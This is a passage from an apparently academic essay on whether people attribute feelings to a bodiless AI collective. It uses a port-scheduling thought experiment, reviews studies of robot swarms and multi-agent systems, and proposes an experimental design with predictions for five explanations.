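These figures are also becoming dated. In a May 2026 review, *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa still relies on the finding that about 20% of US adults think sentient AI already exists, and adds that people attribute far less sentience to AI than to living things. The surveys in the table took place in 2024 or earlier, so respondents had not used the systems available in late 2026. Experience with chatbots may raise the figures. Ladak and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jacobs and others in which people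 attributed more agency and feeling to ChatGPT after reading its replies to just three short prompts.

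## What each explanation predicts for an AI collective without a body

ChatGPT, the robot puppy Jennie and the imaginary colleague Emma are all individuals. An AI collective is a group of AI systems, often copies of one model, that act together towards shared goals. It has plans, as Acme does, but it can hold a conversation without an employee speaking for it, and its members may have no feelings.

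### Two thousand copies run a port

Imagine a container port where two thousand copies of a language model schedule where and when each ship docks, and which cranes and tugs it gets. The copies share one memory, so whatever one learns, the others know a moment later. They have no robots, and people operate the cranes and tugs on written instructions. The copies run on rented computers and often move from one to another. People talk to the collective through a chat window, and whichever copy is free replies. One night, an error in the schedule nearly makes two ships collide. The next morning, somebody asks a harbour pilot whether the collective is distressed about it.

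The functional-role explanation predicts that the pilot will consider what distress would change. If she knows only that the collective corrected the schedule, she should deny that it is distressed, since its beliefs and goals are enough to explain the correction. But suppose that for the next week the collective keeps ships further apart than its own risk estimates require, puts off difficult manoeuvres and asks the harbour master to close the berth where the ships nearly collided. Distress would explain this behaviour and beliefs about risk don't, so she should become more willing to say that the collective is distressed. Her willingness should increase less if she thinks of distress in terms of concrete symptoms such as loss of sleep or appetite, which the collective can't have. Sytsma and Machery suspected that people think of depression this way.

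The embodiment hypothesis predicts that people will deny that an AI collective has feelings, whatever it does, because it has no living tissue or human form. The collective runs on rented computers, but these are no more its body than warehouses are a company's. People should therefore rate its capacity for feeling about as low as a company's.

The AGENCY model makes no clear prediction. The collective has no eyes and doesn't move, but it does respond when people talk to it, which a company itself seldom does. Arico and colleagues list interaction as only one example of an agent cue, which leaves open whether it is enough by itself. If it is, the pilot should be quickly inclined to see the collective as distressed, though she may reject that view on reflection.

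It may also matter whether she has used the chat window herself. Beier and Carey suggest that infants use one mechanism to detect agents that respond to them and another to detect agents that they see respond to somebody else. If adults judge feelings in a similar way, a pilot who chats with the collective should get a stronger impression of distress than one who only reads the transcript.

Under the explanation in terms of members, the prediction depends on whether people think each copy can feel. If the pilot thinks the copies feel nothing, displacement can't make her deny the collective's distress, so one reason for denying feelings to Acme doesn't apply to the collective. If she thinks every copy is distressed, she should be less willing to say that the collective is. A distributive reading predicts the opposite. If "the collective is distressed" means that the copies are, she should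 reject it when she thinks they feel nothing and accept it when she thinks they are all distressed. Copies of one model with one memory would also probably react alike, unlike Acme's employees.

The pilot might not realise that she is dealing with a group. According to NCM's *A robot of many minds*, an essay from an Australian museum, people who use systems of many AI agents usually meet a single voice or chat window and often don't know about the agents behind it. Her answer would then be about one AI, and the predictions about members wouldn't apply.

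### Four changes to the collective

Most of the explanations are consistent with a low rating in the original case, so changing one feature at a time would distinguish them better. The collective could operate the cranes and other machines itself, or an animated face could appear in the chat window. The near miss could alter its decisions for a week, as described above. Or the copies could be separate minds, each with feelings of its own. The table shows how each change should affect ratings of the collective's capacity for feeling.

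| Change | Functional-role explanation | Embodiment hypothesis | AGENCY model | Displacement | Distributive reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fleet of machines | no change | rise if any physical body will do, otherwise no change | rise | no change | no change |
| Add an animated face | no change | rise if a humanlike appearance is enough, otherwise no change | rise | no change | no change |
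| Make distress alter decisions | rise | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| Make the copies separate minds that feel | no change | no change | no change | fall | rise |

The fleet is the least certain case for the embodiment hypothesis, because people may not regard forty machines as one body. Roboticists call one identity that controls many robot bodies "one-for-all" or a hive mind, according to *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026). But St-Onge, Levillain and colleagues write in *Collective expression* (2019) that a robot swarm has no body to express feelings with, even though each robot has one. If ordinary people agree, adding machines will make no difference under any version of the hypothesis. Under the AGENCY model, the machines must move in the right way. A tractor that swerves to avoid a dog supplies a cue, while a crane that slides slowly along a rail probably doesn't.

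"No change" for the AGENCY model in the third row assumes that the collective writes the same messages in the chat window with and without the distress, since different messages would change the interaction too. One experiment with a single robot shows how easily these features get mixed up. In *Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?* (2023), people who saw the humanoid robot NAO malfunction, ask for help and show fear rated it as more capable of emotion than a control group did. This fits the functional-role explanation, but NAO also displayed its fear with a humanlike body.

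The last row is about feelings, so displacement predicts no change if the copies have separate minds that only think and plan. However, separate minds might make the group seem less close-knit, and earlier studies found that people see less mind in loose groups. A fall in the feelings people attribute to the group would therefore support displacement only if it was larger when the copies had feelings than when they only had separate thoughts.

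### The nearest studies

Nobody appears to have published ratings of how much a bodiless AI collective can feel, so these predictions are untested. Researchers have studied groups of robots, which have bodies, and have asked other questions about groups of AI agents.

Fraune, Nishiwaki and colleagues (2017), in *Threatening Flocks and Mindful Snowflakes*, compared reactions to single robots, varied groups of robots and cohesive groups in the United States and Japan. In both countries, people saw more mind in the varied groups than in single robots. They found the cohesive groups more threatening than the varied ones. The first result suggests that belonging to a group needn't make machines seem mindless. But the port's copies are all alike, so they are more like the cohesive groups. The finding also concerns mind in general, not feeling.

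Researchers have asked about emotion more directly in studies of swarms. Santos and Egerstedt (2020) designed six patterns of movement for a group of simulated robots, each meant to express a different emotion. They showed videos of the patterns to 45 people, who chose one of the six emotions for each. Participants chose the intended emotion 64% of the time for happiness and sadness and 40% of the time for fear and disgust, while guessing would be right 17% of the time. St-Onge and colleagues had choreographers design similar patterns for six small robots on a table, then asked 41 people how strongly each pattern evoked each emotion. The highest average ratings were only about two on a seven-point scale.

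Much of the difference between the two studies' results may come from their different questions. People can name an emotion when they have to, but mostly say they see little emotion when they are free to say so. Neither study measured whether people thought the swarm felt anything, and people can recognise that a mask looks sad without thinking that it is sad.

Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026), in *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, ran the same programs in public performances on three swarms, one of tabletop robots, one of small flying robots and one of human-sized robots with arms. The 54 spectators who answered questionnaires found the tabletop robots the most sympathetic and the least hostile, and many described them as insects or cells that worked together as a community. They described the human-sized robots as dancers and swans, but also as a threat. Reactions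 clearly differed with the type of body, but the swarms also differed in sound and staging. Spectators can also find a group sympathetic without thinking that it can feel.

Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026), in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, controlled the differences more closely. They showed 90 people simulated teams of ten robots searching for a target. People saw a team as warmer when robots that knew the target's position spent longer passing it on to others, but the robots' speed made no reliable difference. This shows that people judge a group of machines partly by how its members work together. But "warm" here meant friendly, approachable or cooperative, and people can find a company friendly and still deny that it feels anything.

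The port collective is closer to the AI agents in studies of social influence, which don't involve robots. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) and *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) both studied how groups of agents sway people's opinions. In *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026), Yu, Wu and Lan had 20 people keep diaries for a week while using Social.AI, an app that surrounds each user with AI followers. The users brought social expectations to these followers but often tired of them, partly because their replies were so similar. None of these studies measured what people thought a whole group could feel.

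*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that the public readily attributed consciousness to agents on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. Humans had heavily influenced most of the content that triggered these attributions, so people may have been responding to human writing. They also saw consciousness in individual agents, which is different from seeing it in the forum as a whole.

### An experiment on the port

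An experiment could make the four changes independently. The collective would either control the machines or leave them to human drivers, have a face or not, and either change its decisions after the near miss or keep deciding as before. The copies would be one shared mind, separate minds without feelings, or separate minds with feelings. Combining these options gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 versions, and each participant would see only one.

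Participants would chat with the collective for a few minutes and read a log of its decisions. They would then have two seconds to answer yes or no to "The collective can feel distress", as in the timed task by Arico and colleagues. After that, they would give a considered rating from 0 to 100. They would also rate the collective's ability to plan and the feelings of an average copy. Two comparison cases would do the same work: a single AI, and a company of two thousand human schedulers who share their records and answer through one chat window. Each would have one version in which distress alters decisions and one in which it doesn't.

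The most informative comparison involves both distress and machines. Let D be 1 if the near miss alters the collective's decisions and 0 if it doesn't, and let M be 1 if the collective controls the machines and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over the other features, the rating of its feelings is:

rating = a + dD + mM + kDM

Here a is the rating with neither feature, d is the effect of altered decisions when the collective has no machines, m is the effect of the machines alone, and k is any extra effect of having both. The functional-role explanation predicts that d is above zero and that m and k are zero. If people instead require a physical body and count the fleet of machines as a body, d should be zero, but k could be well above zero because a body is necessary for feeling but not sufficient. The average effect of altered decisions, taken across collectives with and without machines, could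 be above zero under either explanation, so it would not distinguish them.

With 80 people per version, or 1,920 in all, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.18 standard deviations or a k of 0.26. Comparing the collective with the single AI or the company would need larger groups, because two groups of 80 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least 0.44 standard deviations.

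Researchers should use words for feelings in the descriptions only to state whether the copies have feelings. In the versions with altered decisions, they could write in the log that the near miss put the collective in "state 7", and then describe what it did differently. To avoid later arguments about which effects were missing, they should first ask other people what a distressed organisation would do, and write the log from those answers.

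They also have to stop participants from inferring new abilities from the machines, a problem that *Attribution functionalism* raises about earlier experiments. Real robots make this difficult. When Imran and colleagues ran the same circling program on two kinds of robot, the tabletop robots took about 8 seconds to complete a circle and the flying robots about 100. In the port experiment, everyone could watch the same film of tractors and cranes. Half would be told that the collective was driving the machines, and half that people were driving them on its instructions. Participants should also list what the collective could do if it were distressed. If those told that the collective was driving list more, any higher rating they give may come from those abilities instead of the body.

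Names and voices can affect whether people see one mind or many. *You Had Me at Hello* (Bejarano, Reig and colleagues, 2022) showed 166 people animated scenes in which three robots at a help desk introduced themselves. Among answers that said how the robots were related, 27% treated them as one entity when they shared a name and voice, compared with 2% when each had its own. One participant wrote that "Riley is the mind behind the three, interconnected units." When only one robot spoke and had a name, 21% saw a supervisor and subordinates. People might take the chat window for the collective's supervisor, so participants need to know that any copy can reply.

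When the copies have feelings, there is a particular risk that participants will read claims about the collective as claims about each copy. Word order made a large difference in Cooley and colleagues' descriptions of an accounting firm, so the port descriptions should always name the collective before the copies. Researchers should also ask participants whom they had in mind, since some may have been thinking of the crane drivers or the engineers who built the system.

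Saying that the copies can feel may also change what people think they can do. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) report in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience* that describing an AI as sentient made it seem more autonomous, and that this effect was larger than the effect of describing an AI as autonomous on how sentient it seemed. Ratings of the copies' autonomy would show whether the description had changed it here.

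Participants may also mean different things by the same rating. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, found that people disagree about whether robots' mental states are real, and many take no side. The experiment should therefore ask participants whether the collective would really feel distress or whether "distress" is only a useful way to describe its state.

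### What would count against each explanation

If altered decisions raised the distress rating of a collective with no machines and no face, the strict embodiment hypothesis would be wrong about distress. Readers may picture a ghost with a body, but they would find it harder to picture one for two thousand copies on rented computers. If the rating didn't rise, even among participants who could explain how the near miss had changed the collective's decisions, that would be strong evidence against the functional-role explanation. If the machines affected the rating, that would also count against the view that only function directly guides judgements, provided participants thought the collective could do the same things without them.

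The AGENCY model would lose support if the face made no difference to the two-second answers. Considered ratings are a weaker test of this model. Another group could read a transcript instead of chatting, to test the effect of conversation separately. If chatting made no difference to the two-second answers, that would cast doubt on whether responsive conversation works as a cue for adults.

If giving the copies feelings neither lowered nor raised the collective's rating, that would count against both displacement and the distributive reading, as long as participants had accepted that the copies could feel. However, the two effects might cancel out if some people read the sentences one way and some the other, so researchers should also look at the spread of the answers. A fall could also be hard to detect, because people in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* gave even advanced AI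 low ratings for feeling, and a rating that starts near zero can't fall far. Versions where some other change had raised the rating would test displacement more fairly.

The single AI would help test the idea that people deny feelings to anything made up of other agents. If they do, they should rate the collective below the single AI even when the collective's copies feel nothing. Equal ratings would count against this idea unless both were close to zero.

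The human company is harder to compare directly with the AI collective, because people may distrust machines that seem to have feelings. The company could therefore score higher even if its employees' feelings lower its rating. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing how much each rating rises when distress alters decisions. The functional-role explanation predicts that both will rise. If only the company's rating rose, people would be treating the same change in behaviour as evidence of feeling in a human group but not in an artificial one.
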